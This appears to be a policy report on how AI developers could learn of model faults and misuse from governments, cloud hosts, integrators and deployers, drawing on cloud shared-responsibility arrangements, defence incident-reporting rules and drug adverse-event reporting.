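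The four agreements signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI include an information-sharing provision. Under it, the Department may give the companies test data for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, partly to guide how they develop and release their technology. The Department could report a model's failures the same way, but the provision, as The Intercept describes it, does not require this.

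### Should a supplier check how the military uses its model?

The government's first argument is about accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the Department in the appeals court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". The public can vote out a president who misuses the armed forces, but it has no comparable control over a software company. In the statement that includes Thayer's comment, AFPI also accepts that courts must be able to review national security decisions.

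Practical problems support the same conclusion. A senior official told Axios that the boundaries of Anthropic's two prohibitions were unclear, and that the Department couldn't negotiate each use separately. According to Albergotti, military planners worry that they will rely on a product from a company like Palantir and discover during an operation that they are no longer allowed to use it. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders told the Department in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's answer during a fight. The District Court, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

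These are strong arguments against letting a supplier approve operations or switch off a model while soldiers depend on it, but they are much weaker against reports after the event, which leave the commander in control. Albergotti compares the developer to the maker of a fighter jet, which warns that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works for restrictions on use. But the manufacturer also needs to know if a wing cracks well below the limit, or it may build the next plane with the same defect.

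The developers mainly argue that a promise is weak if nobody can check it. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. Since Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, that confidence had to rest largely on what others told it. OpenAI makes the same criticism of developers that rely mainly on usage policies, and presents its classifiers as the solution. The District Court, relying on a press report, says Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo. The two companies compete for the same customer, but both objections are fair, because Anthropic could not observe violations and OpenAI may see a request without learning enough to judge it.

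The "lawful use" standard has the same weakness, because somebody has to find out whether a particular use was lawful. A developer can't easily do this without the operational facts, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The unit that used the model has the facts but would be judging itself. An independent body inside government could review the facts without giving the supplier a say in operations.

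### Who could receive reports inside government

Different reports would suit different bodies. The table lists three proposals for handling reports about AI models, none of which describes current practice.

| Body | What it could do with a report | What the developer might learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Investigate a possible breach of law or contract | Perhaps nothing | Slow, and with limited power over some sensitive matters |
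| Cleared evaluators | Reproduce a fault and look for its cause | An invented prompt that triggers the fault | The agency controls their access and what they may release |
| Test institute | Compare faults from several agencies | Which faults recur, and in which versions | Agencies have to send it reports |

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse within a government agency. The Department of Defense's inspector general has cleared investigators who can examine classified records. US law protects contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting some kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general. A cleared OpenAI researcher who suspected illegal surveillance could therefore report it to the inspector general without revealing secrets to anyone at head office.

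This route suits suspected abuse better than technical faults. An investigation can take months, and investigators may lack the expertise to explain why a model misread a date. The Secretary of Defense can also stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans, although Congress must then receive an explanation.

Evaluators with security clearances could run the original messages through a copy of the model on the classified system, establish that the order of day and month caused the date error, and write invented examples for release. They could work for the agency or an outside testing company. A separate team would have more time for this than the analysts and less reason than the developer to play down a fault.

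A test institute could compare results from many agencies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran the workshops on monitoring, is one candidate. If five agencies reported the same error, the institute could tell the developer that the error was widespread without naming any of the agencies. It could count cases from approved summaries, but it would need cleared staff and secure premises to examine the original cases.

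Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, is a partial precedent for turning secret knowledge into something a developer can use. Anthropic said in 2025 that the agency's specialists had tested Claude for nuclear risks and given the company a list of warning signs that its engineers could use to build a classifier. The work was meant to prevent misuse by the public, so it doesn't show that the government reports failures from its own classified use.

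OpenAI's description of its agreement does not mention an inspector general, outside evaluators or a test institute. The blacked-out oversight section may mention them, and classified arrangements may exist elsewhere. OpenAI says the Department plans a working group of AI developers, cloud companies, and the Department's own policy and operational staff. The group could agree on a standard form for reporting faults, but it would be a poor judge of suspected abuse because its members include both the suppliers and the customer.

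For the date error, the form could give only the model version, the invented message, the number of failures in 100 attempts and a severity rating. It would leave out the unit, the operation and the real dates. The developer could work on the fault with all 40 of its uncleared staff and send back a corrected model with a note of what had changed. The evaluators could then check the correction by running the original messages again on the classified system, which only they could do.

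## What cloud shared-responsibility arrangements offer as a template

Cloud companies and their customers have long run systems that neither side can see in full. The cloud company often can't tell whether an employee or a thief is using a customer's account, and the customer can't inspect the data centre that holds its files. They manage this through shared responsibility, a written division of security tasks between provider and customer. A developer that depends on hosts, integrators and deployers could divide tasks the same way, but this wouldn't oblige anyone to report what they find, because that duty comes from separate laws and contract terms.

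### How the model divides the work

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that creates virtual machines, while the customer protects what it runs on that infrastructure.

The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. If the software firm behind the hospital's scheduling product rents a virtual machine, the firm must install the operating system's security updates. If it keeps the appointments in one of AWS's managed databases, AWS maintains the operating system, and the firm manages the data, its encryption options and the permissions to read it.

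Google Cloud and Microsoft draw the line in much the same way. The table combines the three companies' accounts.

| Task | Rented virtual machine | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and physical network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Both | Provider |
| Data, accounts and access rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |

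Cloud shared-responsibility arrangements usually divide tasks between the provider and the customer. AWS, for instance, lists patching as a shared control, but AWS patches its infrastructure and the customer patches its own operating systems and applications. To check that AWS has done its part, the customer relies largely on AWS's compliance documents.

The main benefit is that when the document assigns a job to one side, that side cannot assume the other is doing it. Pratt and Tanjaya found AI companies making this assumption.

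### The versions for AI services

Microsoft splits an AI service into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and people's use of the application. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer generally secures it. In the hospital's case, the cloud company would filter harmful requests and outputs. The software firm would build a second safety system to inspect the prompts its software assembles and the tools connected to that software. The hospital would write rules for acceptable use and train its staff.

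A shared-responsibility arrangement puts some defence against misuse in every layer, but it doesn't oblige the company in one layer to tell the others what it has found. If a software firm's safety system catches a new kind of attack, the firm has met its responsibility once it blocks the attack.

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts customers into five scopes by how much of the model and its data they own. The hospital is in Scope 2, like AWS's example of an organisation that buys a scheduling application with an AI feature. The software firm is in Scope 3 because it builds its own application on another company's model. AWS lists five areas to work on: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. It does not list monitoring for misuse as a separate area, and it mentions the developer mainly as a company whose legal terms the customer should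 read.

In its Bedrock documentation, AWS makes customers responsible for whatever they and their end users put into a model, and for what comes out. AWS says that it "may use" automated detection to enforce its own rules and the developer's. For most models, AWS therefore reserves the right to look for misuse but doesn't commit to doing so, which means a developer can't rely on it.

Only Google's version mentions reporting. Google Cloud tells customers of its AI platform to monitor their own applications for security incidents and to report them to Google "as necessary", which a customer could reasonably read as never requiring a report. The hospital's missed scan might not count as a security incident, and if the model came from another developer, Google would still have to pass the report on to the company that could correct it.

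All three versions essentially divide responsibility between two parties. Google's 2025 paper on AI security sorts each topic under "What we do" and "What you should consider", which leaves no obvious place for a third company's duties. On Bedrock, the developer is also excluded by technical means. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps an account for each developer in each region, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access.

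AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* divides incident response along the same line, with AWS handling incidents in the Bedrock service itself and the customer handling those on its own side. Neither is clearly responsible for a fault in the model. When the hospital product has trouble with unfamiliar abbreviations, for example, Bedrock is running normally and the firm's software has no bug.

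### Duties to pass information on

The developer could still learn nothing even if every party carried out its assigned tasks. Google Cloud acknowledges that incident management is "often overlooked" and that the responsibilities of the provider and customer are hard to define there. Lawmakers and a large customer have dealt with this problem for security breaches through two older rules.

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. Here the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the software firm is its processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. The cloud company is a further processor working for the firm, and the GDPR requires the firm to pass its own data-protection duties on to the cloud company by contract.

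Suppose a thief copies stored prompts containing patients' names from the cloud company's machines. The cloud company tells the firm, and the firm must tell the hospital "without undue delay" after learning of the breach. The hospital must then notify the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Its notice describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the steps taken in response. The hospital can send any missing facts later. If the risk to patients is high, Article 34 requires the hospital to tell them too.

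Article 33 does not give processors a deadline in hours. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers that the controller's 72 hours generally start when the processor informs the controller. If the cloud company and the firm each took two days, the authority could learn of the theft a week after it was discovered, even though the hospital met its deadline. Many customers therefore write a deadline in hours into the contract.

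The US Department of Defense instead writes cybersecurity duties into its contracts, using clause 252.204-7012 of its procurement rules (the DFARS). The relevant part of the rules, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, covers sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers. The events that trigger a report, as quoted in Aprio's *What Are the Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Department of Defense Contractors?* (2021), include any cyber incident that affects such a computer system or the protected information on it.

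For example, a small machine shop makes parts for a subcontractor on a missile programme and finds that an intruder has copied its drawings. The shop has 72 hours from the discovery to report the theft directly to the Department through a website, which automatically assigns the report a number. The shop gives that number to the subcontractor, which passes it to the prime contractor, the company that deals with the Department. The shop must also hand over any malicious software it has isolated and, on request, give the Department its disks or access to its equipment.

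The shop has these duties because of a flow-down clause. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a contractor must include the clause in any subcontract that involves the protected information or operationally critical support. ND-ISAC is an organisation through which defence companies share threat information.

This design avoids the loss of information that builds up when each company decides whether to forward a report. The details go straight to the party that needs them, while the companies in between learn from the number that an incident occurred. The rules also make it safer to report honestly, because a report is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate, and the Department must protect commercially sensitive details in it. Outside specialists who analyse reports for the Department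 may use the information only within set limits.

However, neither rule would give a developer the information it needs. A security breach triggers both, so they wouldn't ordinarily cover a missed scan or a criminal who uses a paid account to write malware. Both also require suppliers to report to their customers, whereas a developer is a supplier that needs reports from its customers. The Department can require reports because it pays for the work, and even its clause doesn't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

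A developer has leverage because it controls access to the model. Anthropic already uses this leverage on Bedrock, where a customer that doesn't meet the retention requirement can't run Fable 5. A developer could similarly make incident reporting a condition of access and require hosts and integrators to pass that condition on.

### The 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online

A 2023 case shows what happens when a party has a task but lacks the records to perform it. In May, a hacking group linked to China began reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the group had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The group used the key to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts,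 but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group open government and company mailboxes as well. Microsoft was responsible for both the key and the checks.

A customer, the State Department, was the first to notice. On 15 June its security team saw anomalies in access to the department's mail, and the next day the team received several alerts from a rule it had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. State could use that log only because it had bought a licence that included Microsoft's premium logging.

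The State Department contacted Microsoft on 16 June, a month after the intruders' first known access on 15 May. Microsoft eventually found victims at 22 organisations, including the department, and 503 related personal accounts around the world. The intruders had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Department of Commerce did not have the premium licence. On 23 June Microsoft told Commerce that intruders had gained access to its data, at first dating the entry to 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft later supplied showed access on 6 June. Microsoft switched on premium logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity, because Microsoft had never collected the older data for a customer without the licence. Commerce asked for the logs that Microsoft's own teams had used and received some, but could not complete its assessment. British investigators could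 not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, because the British victims also lacked the premium logs.

Under every version of shared responsibility, Commerce was responsible for its own data and accounts, but it could not meet that responsibility without the logs. An integrator on Bedrock that never turned on prompt logging has the same problem when AWS asks about a suspicious request.

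Having the logs was not enough either. State's team had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult. A hospital with a month of logged prompts is unlikely to do better unless someone supplies the software to search them.

Microsoft also lacked the records to establish how or when the group had stolen the key. Its logs normally went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before 15 May. Microsoft waited until it was more certain of the facts before contacting the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. A host that suspects a fault in a developer's model could easily do the same, because an early report may prove wrong, but the delay may make the report useless.

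Warnings to the victims often failed as well. Some took Microsoft's messages for spam, so the FBI decided to notify every account owner it had identified. A reporting arrangement should require recipients to acknowledge warnings, because sending an email doesn't show that anyone has read it.

In July 2023 Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost, and that it would keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quotes security specialist Nathan McNulty as saying that standard customers would not get MailItemsAccessed, the email-access log, until September 2024, about 15 months after State's discovery. Federal agencies were due to get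 the expanded logs sooner. In February 2024 CISA announced that every agency using the audit product would have them, whatever its licence, and that Microsoft would turn them on automatically.

The Board recommended that all cloud companies log every access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and keep the logs for at least six months at no extra charge.

### Blame and "shared fate"

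Critics argue that shared responsibility lets providers shift blame to customers. Google Cloud attributes most cloud security breaches to misconfiguration, meaning badly chosen settings. Because customers are responsible for the settings, most breaches are formally their fault, even if the provider designed a confusing product with unsafe defaults. The Board, quoting the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, agreed that "end users bear too great a burden".

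Farris made a related complaint in Securosis about Bedrock's data-sharing setting. Farris accepted that the customer is responsible for its configuration, but argued that it can't take responsibility for a setting it has never heard of.

Google's reply to such criticism is "shared fate". Google Cloud says that shared responsibility "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security, and that the provider should help customers do their part. It offers ready-made configurations with its security recommendations switched on, tools that check whether the customer has drifted from them, and an insurance programme with Munich Re and Allianz. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Google's Nick Godfrey argues that the older boundaries are too rigid and can leave gaps. Dark Reading's *Why Shared Fate Is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* describes the provider as stepping in where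 shared responsibility fails.

Safe defaults are an improvement because many customers never change their initial settings. But the scheme delivers less than its name suggests. Google Cloud describes the insurance as a way to manage "the risks that you must accept", so the customer still bears those risks, and the insurers pay for covered losses. Google also sells many of the products it recommends here.

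For AI models, the useful idea in shared fate is that whoever wants a task done should make it easy. A developer could give integrators software that records the model version, attaches an identifier for each user and prepares an incident report from the log. The scheduling firm would then have far less work when the hospital complained. The firm would still need to be required to send the report, because making reporting easy won't overcome a commercial reason to keep quiet.

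### How well the template fits AI models

Written divisions of responsibility also work well for monitoring AI models if they name every party and show what each needs from the others. The table sketches this for the hospital's product. The cloud companies' documents mostly lack the information in the right-hand column.

| Task | Who can do it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Detect patterns of misuse | Host or developer | User identifiers from the integrator |
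| Find and block an abusive user | Integrator | A flag with enough detail to locate the request |
| Connect a harm to the model | Deployer | The integrator's prompt log and the model version |
| Correct the model | Developer | A prompt that reproduces the fault, and an account of the harm |
| Warn other users of the same version | Developer, with hosts and integrators | A record of which products contain it |

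Only part of the Board's recommendation on logs applies to AI models. A record of who used which version of a model, and when, is similar to an ordinary access log, and hosts could provide it to every customer by default. Prompts are more sensitive. Requiring every host to keep six months of them would end zero data retention and create a large store of medical and commercial secrets that thieves could steal. Integrators and deployers could keep their own prompt logs for a shorter period, as long as they decide to do so before anything goes wrong.

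Notification clauses need a new trigger, such as serious harm or suspected misuse, and a route to the developer. The Department of Defense's direct report is the better template for this. The hospital could send the details to the developer and give only a report number to the software firm and the cloud company, so that neither could suppress the report. Patient data complicates this, because the hospital would have to remove names or find a legal basis for sending them. The hospital would also need the prompt, which the software firm holds, so the firm would have to be involved to some extent.

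The number of parties is a further difficulty. A cloud company and its customer can settle everything in one contract. In the example, there are four parties, and only three of the six possible pairs have a contract: developer and cloud company, cloud company and software firm, and software firm and hospital. Each contract could be complete on its own terms without requiring anyone to tell the developer about a missed scan. Flow-down clauses can close that gap, but not if any contract in the chain omits them.

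Shared responsibility also relies on the customer's self-interest. A company that leaves its database open loses its own secrets, so it has a reason to do its part even if nobody checks. With an AI model, the injured person may be an outsider, like the patient who missed a scan. The hospital and the firm may both prefer not to investigate, since a finding against the product could lead to a claim against them. Adopting the DFARS provision that a report doesn't by itself prove fault would help, though a private contract can't stop the patient from suing.

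The cloud model works best when the provider and customer are both trying to keep out an intruder. If the customer is the abuser, making it responsible for its end users' requests means relying on it to detect its own abuse. The host or the developer therefore has to keep some monitoring that the customer can't switch off. Microsoft can exempt approved Azure customers from human review of flagged content, and the safety of such exemptions depends on how well the customers are vetted.

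Finally, customers can't repair the model. A company can patch its own operating system, but the scheduling firm can only work around the abbreviation fault, perhaps by spelling out abbreviations before the text reaches the model. Every other product built on that version keeps the fault until the developer corrects it.

Exchange Online's customers couldn't repair its faulty token checks either, but the outcome was better because the State Department warned Microsoft, which ran the service and owned the code. Microsoft could therefore fix the flaw and look for other victims. If the scheduling firm reports the fault to AWS, AWS can't do either alone, because it can't retrain another developer's model or see the customers who use that model on Google's cloud.

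## What drug adverse-event reporting offers as a template

A drug manufacturer sells tablets to wholesalers, a doctor it has never dealt with prescribes them, and a patient takes them at home. If the patient's liver fails, the manufacturer finds out only if somebody reports it. In the field known as pharmacovigilance, regulators have spent decades developing rules that bring such reports up the supply chain. Under these rules, unlike the cloud arrangements, harm to a person triggers a report, and the report goes from the customer's side to the supplier.

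### One report, from patient to regulator

Suppose a 62-year-old woman starts taking a new blood pressure tablet, and three weeks later her skin turns yellow. Doctors admit her to hospital and find that part of her liver has died (hepatic necrosis). Her pharmacist suspects the tablet and, on 2 March, phones the distributor whose number is on the box.

The pharmacist makes this call voluntarily. US law generally doesn't require patients or pharmacists to report a suspected drug reaction, though some countries do require health professionals to report one. The pharmacist could also have reported the reaction directly to the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

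US law imposes duties from this point on, under section 314.80 of Title 21 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*). Because the distributor's name is on the label, it must either report to the FDA itself or forward every report of a serious event to the manufacturer within five calendar days. It must also keep a copy of each report it forwards, with the dates it received and sent it, so an inspector can later see which company caused a delay.

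An event is serious if it results in death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of these. The manufacturer must then decide whether the event was also unexpected, meaning that the drug's label doesn't list it. In the rule's own example, hepatic necrosis is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, because necrosis is more severe.

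The manufacturer must report to the FDA any event that is both serious and unexpected, as soon as possible and no later than 15 calendar days after receiving the information. If the distributor takes its full five days, the manufacturer receives the information on 7 March and must report to the FDA by 22 March, 20 days after the pharmacist's call.

This division of work suits a long chain. The distributor only has to recognise that somebody was seriously hurt, and the manufacturer, which knows the label and the earlier cases, judges whether the event is new. An integrator could likewise forward every case of serious harm to the developer without first deciding whether the model was at fault.

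After the first report, the manufacturer must investigate and send the FDA any new information within 15 days of receiving it. If the hospital won't release the woman's test results, the manufacturer should record its failed attempts to get them. Less urgent events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual. The manufacturer must keep its records of all known events for ten years. If it fails to keep records or report, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug.

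European law also allows 15 days for reporting serious reactions, whether or not they were expected. It allows 90 days for non-serious reactions that occur in the EU. Module VI of the European Medicines Agency's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices* gives detailed guidance. The agency is revising the module to match a new international guideline, E2D(R1). Module VI continues to set the EU's own requirements in the meantime, according to the agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026).

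The 2003 international guideline on drug adverse-event reporting gave too little guidance on newer sources of reports, such as social media. An expert group began revising it in 2019 and finished in 2025, after a consultation that drew about 450 comments (Van Haren, Touraille and Paternoster-Howe, 2025, *ICH E2D and ICH E2B updates*). Rules for AI incidents would need to be quicker to change, since most AI products have existed for less than six years.

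### The four elements of a valid report

A report needs only four things to qualify for submission to a regulator: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), the American edition of the international guideline, explains how to apply them. The reporter doesn't have to show that the drug caused the event. When a patient or health professional reports an event on their own initiative, regulators assume that person suspects the drug caused it.

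"Identifiable" means there is evidence of a real person. For the patient, an age or sex is enough. Under the US rule, the manufacturer should replace the patient's name with a code. A message that "a few patients" had jaundice doesn't qualify until the manufacturer can connect the event to a particular patient. A social media username alone isn't enough either.

An earlier version of Module VI of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* tells companies to record a case for their safety evaluations even if it lacks one of the four elements, and to try to obtain the missing facts. It also says that if a patient blames the drug and the doctor disagrees, the company must include both opinions and may not reclassify the case as unrelated.

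The table applies the four elements to the cases of the woman's liver and the patient who missed a scan because the hospital's scheduling product dropped him from a list.

| Element | Drug report | Missed-scan report | Who knows it in the AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Woman, 62 | Man, 55 | Hospital |
| Reporter | Pharmacist | Emergency doctor | Hospital |
| Product | Name of the tablet | Name of the scheduling product, and the model version | Hospital knows the product; integrator knows the version |
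| Event | Hepatic necrosis | Scan missed after a referral disappeared | Hospital |

The product is the hardest of the four basic facts to report. A full US drug report includes the lot number, which identifies the batch and is printed on the box for the pharmacist to read. Hospital staff can't tell from the date alone which model version they used. The integrator could attach a reference number to every output and use it to find the prompt and model version in its log. The hospital could then report all four facts immediately, and the integrator could add the technical details later.

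The integrator has to keep its log long enough for this to work. The missed scan was discovered six weeks after the model produced the faulty list, and by then AWS would have deleted any prompt it kept for only 30 days. Drug manufacturers rarely face this problem, because hospitals keep patients' medical records for years.

Misuse of an AI model may have no equivalent of the patient to identify. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar gap when someone catches a medication error in time, such as when a nurse notices the wrong drug before giving it. Some countries require companies to report these near misses, and the reports need only the other three elements. A report of attempted fraud with an AI model could likewise leave out the victim.

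US law also makes it easier for companies to report honestly. Submitting a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the manufacturer or distributor that submits it can still deny that it did. Without this protection, a company's lawyers would have a reason to delay every report until the company had finished its investigation.

### Safety-data agreements and the awareness date

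Several companies may handle one drug. For example, a manufacturer might license it to a partner in another country and hire a call centre to answer patients' questions. Any of them could be the first to hear of an adverse event. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to agree in writing with their partners on how and how quickly they will exchange safety information, and on who will report to which regulator. If they don't agree on who reports, two companies might each report the same patient, or each assume that the other had.

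The industry calls such a contract a pharmacovigilance agreement. *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), from the trade association Medicines for Europe, notes two situations in which EU guidance requires one: a partnership that directly or indirectly affects the manufacturer's safety system, and the subcontracting of safety tasks. The agreement can be a separate document, an annex or a single clause. The association sees no need for an additional agreement where a party receives a report only by accident and its procedures already require it to forward the report. This is reasonable, since getting the report to the manufacturer matters more than having another contract.

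*Responsibilities of MAHs participating in work sharing initiatives* (2017), from the British medicines regulator MHRA, quotes EU guidance that a drug manufacturer always keeps "ultimate responsibility" for safety tasks, even when it delegates them. The regulator also expects contracts to let the manufacturer audit the third parties it relies on.

The manufacturer's reporting deadline runs from the awareness date, or "day zero", which is the day its own staff, or a third party acting on its behalf, has enough information to know that the four elements are present. If that third party is slow to pass the information on, the manufacturer has less time to report.

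Suppose the pharmacist had phoned the manufacturer's call centre instead of the distributor. The operator notes all four elements on 2 March but doesn't forward them until 12 March, which leaves the manufacturer five days to meet its 17 March deadline. If the call centre forwards the report on 18 March, the deadline has passed before the manufacturer learns of the report. The FDA therefore advises partners to exchange data as quickly as possible.

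The call centre acts for the manufacturer, so what it knows counts as the manufacturer's knowledge. But the distributor had a legal duty of its own, so the manufacturer's 15 days began only when the manufacturer received the report.

Both methods could be useful for AI models, but for different parties. A host that reviews flagged content to meet a developer's safety requirements resembles the call centre. If the developer were treated as knowing whatever the host knows, it would have a strong reason to insist on quick reports, and it could negotiate audits with a handful of cloud companies. An integrator resembles the distributor, because it sells its own product for its own profit. A developer with 20,000 integrators can't audit them all, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible for a complaint that one integrator hasn't read. A separate five-day reporting duty for the integrator would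 put the pressure on the company that can act. AI laws set their own deadlines, and not all of them follow one of these two methods.

A drug manufacturer must regularly check the websites and apps it controls for adverse-event reports. Its reporting clock starts when somebody posts the four elements there, even if no employee has read the post. It doesn't have to search other people's sites, but an employee who comes across a report on one must pass it on. Under such a rule, an AI developer couldn't avoid responsibility for reports on its own feedback form or community forum by leaving them unread.

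### Finding a signal in incomplete reports

One report of liver failure proves little, because people's livers also fail for other reasons. Analysts therefore look for a signal, a pattern in many reports that justifies an investigation. A common method is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a particular harm appears in the reports on one product with how often it appears in the reports on all other products:

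Proportional reporting ratio = (share of the product's reports that name the harm) ÷ (share of all other products' reports that name the harm)

Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports, of which 200 concern the blood pressure tablet.

| | Reports that name liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other products | 98 | 9,800 | 1% |

The ratio is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. If the tablet's reports resembled those for other drugs, only about two of the 200 would mention liver failure. Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation* (2001). They suggested that a signal should have a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a value of at least 4 on the chi-squared test, which measures how far a result departs from what chance would produce. The tablet easily meets all three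 conditions, with a chi-squared value above 100.

The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people took each drug. It can also be used when many reports are missing. If doctors reported only one in 20 cases of every harm from every drug, both shares would stay roughly the same, but the method fails when reporting is uneven.

A high ratio doesn't establish cause. Doctors might prescribe this tablet mainly to people with damaged livers because the alternatives are worse for them. The ratio would then be high even if the tablet were harmless.

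The ratio also doesn't measure how often the harm occurs. Suppose 94% of cases went unreported, so that the 20 reports represent about 333 cases of liver failure. That would be about one in 3,000 users if a million people took the tablet and about one in 30 if only 10,000 did, but the ratio would be 10 in both cases.

The ratio can also change while the danger stays the same. If another 800 patients report nausea from the tablet, the 20 liver reports become 2% of 1,000 reports, and the ratio falls from 10 to 2. If a newspaper article about the tablet instead prompts another 20 people to report old cases of liver failure, liver reports make up 40 of 220, and the ratio rises to about 18. Regulators call the second effect stimulated reporting.

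Duplicate reports are a particular problem when there are few reports overall. The woman, her pharmacist and her hospital doctor might each report the same liver failure, which would be enough to meet the minimum of three reports. The same could happen with the missed scan if the patient, the hospital and the software firm all wrote to the developer. A shared case number, like the one US defence contractors pass up their supply chain, would help.

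A developer could use the ratio to compare products or model versions if the reports identify the model. Suppose 30 hospital products run on the same version, and each has two reports of dropped patients. The model then has 60 reports, but an analyst who knew only the product names would miss the pattern because no product reaches the minimum of three.

The opposite error is also possible. The 200 reports might concern a scheduling product that used four model versions during the year. If all 20 reports of dropped patients involved one version, and that version accounted for only 50 of the 200 reports, the ratio would be 10 for the product but 40 for that version. Someone who saw only the product's ratio might look for the fault in the integrator's software.

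### How much goes unreported

The usual estimate of how many drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of reported reactions with the number researchers found by other means, such as intensive monitoring of hospital patients. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

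Alatawi and Hansen (2017) compared the reports in the FDA's database with the number of events they expected from other data, and found that the share reported differed enormously between drugs and between types of harm. This variation is a bigger problem than the low average reporting rate. If exactly 94% of events went unreported for every drug, an analyst could multiply the number of reports by about 17 to get the true total. But nobody knows the right multiplier for a particular drug in a particular year.

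*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González and colleagues, 2009) found that many health professionals failed to report because they believed they needed to report only severe reactions. Others lacked time or worried about looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion. García-Abeijón and colleagues updated the review in 2023 and found largely the same attitudes. A short form that accepts mere suspicions addresses some of these concerns, but drug reporting has used such forms for decades and still misses most reactions.

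AI incident reporting is likely to start from a worse position. In the earlier example, the hospital, the software firm and the cloud company each passed on half of the cases they learned about, so 125 of every 1,000 reached the developer. If the hospital reported only 6%, the median rate implied by studies of drug reactions, and the two companies still forwarded half, only 15 would. Most of the loss would then occur at the hospital, where better contracts between the companies can't help. A direct route from the hospital to the developer would raise the total to only 60.

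A developer therefore can't take a lack of reports as evidence that its model is working well. But it can learn something from a few detailed reports, because a model fault that one hospital describes well enough to reproduce exists everywhere that version runs. One patient's liver failure after taking a drug is much harder to reproduce.

### Sentinel and questions that travel to the data

The FDA has a second system, Sentinel, that doesn't depend on anyone submitting a report. The agency built it after Congress ordered it in 2007 to monitor drugs actively. Sentinel is a network of insurers and health-care organisations that keep their own patient records. The FDA piloted it as Mini-Sentinel and launched the full system in 2016.

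Each organisation first converts its data into a common format, so that prescriptions and diagnoses are recorded the same way everywhere. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program to answer it and sends the program to the organisations. Each one runs it on its own computers, checks the output, and usually returns only summary results, such as the number of patients who took a drug and the number who later had a stroke. The patients' records stay with the organisations, and the centre combines the results.

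The blood thinner dabigatran shows why both systems are useful. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older alternative. But doctors already knew that warfarin caused bleeding and had little reason to report it. In 2012 the FDA announced that, according to insurance and administrative data from Mini-Sentinel, new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin.

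The early answer was incomplete. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients adjusted better for differences between the two groups. It found that dabigatran caused fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain but more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines. The reports had therefore pointed to a real problem but greatly exaggerated the difference between the drugs.

This design could suit AI customers who keep prompts in their own storage, as some monitoring schemes for frontier models now allow. Suppose a developer learns of a new phrasing that gets past its safeguards. It could send a search program to 300 customers, and each would return only the number of matches. If seven customers reported a total of 45 matches, the developer would know that the technique was spreading without seeing any prompts.

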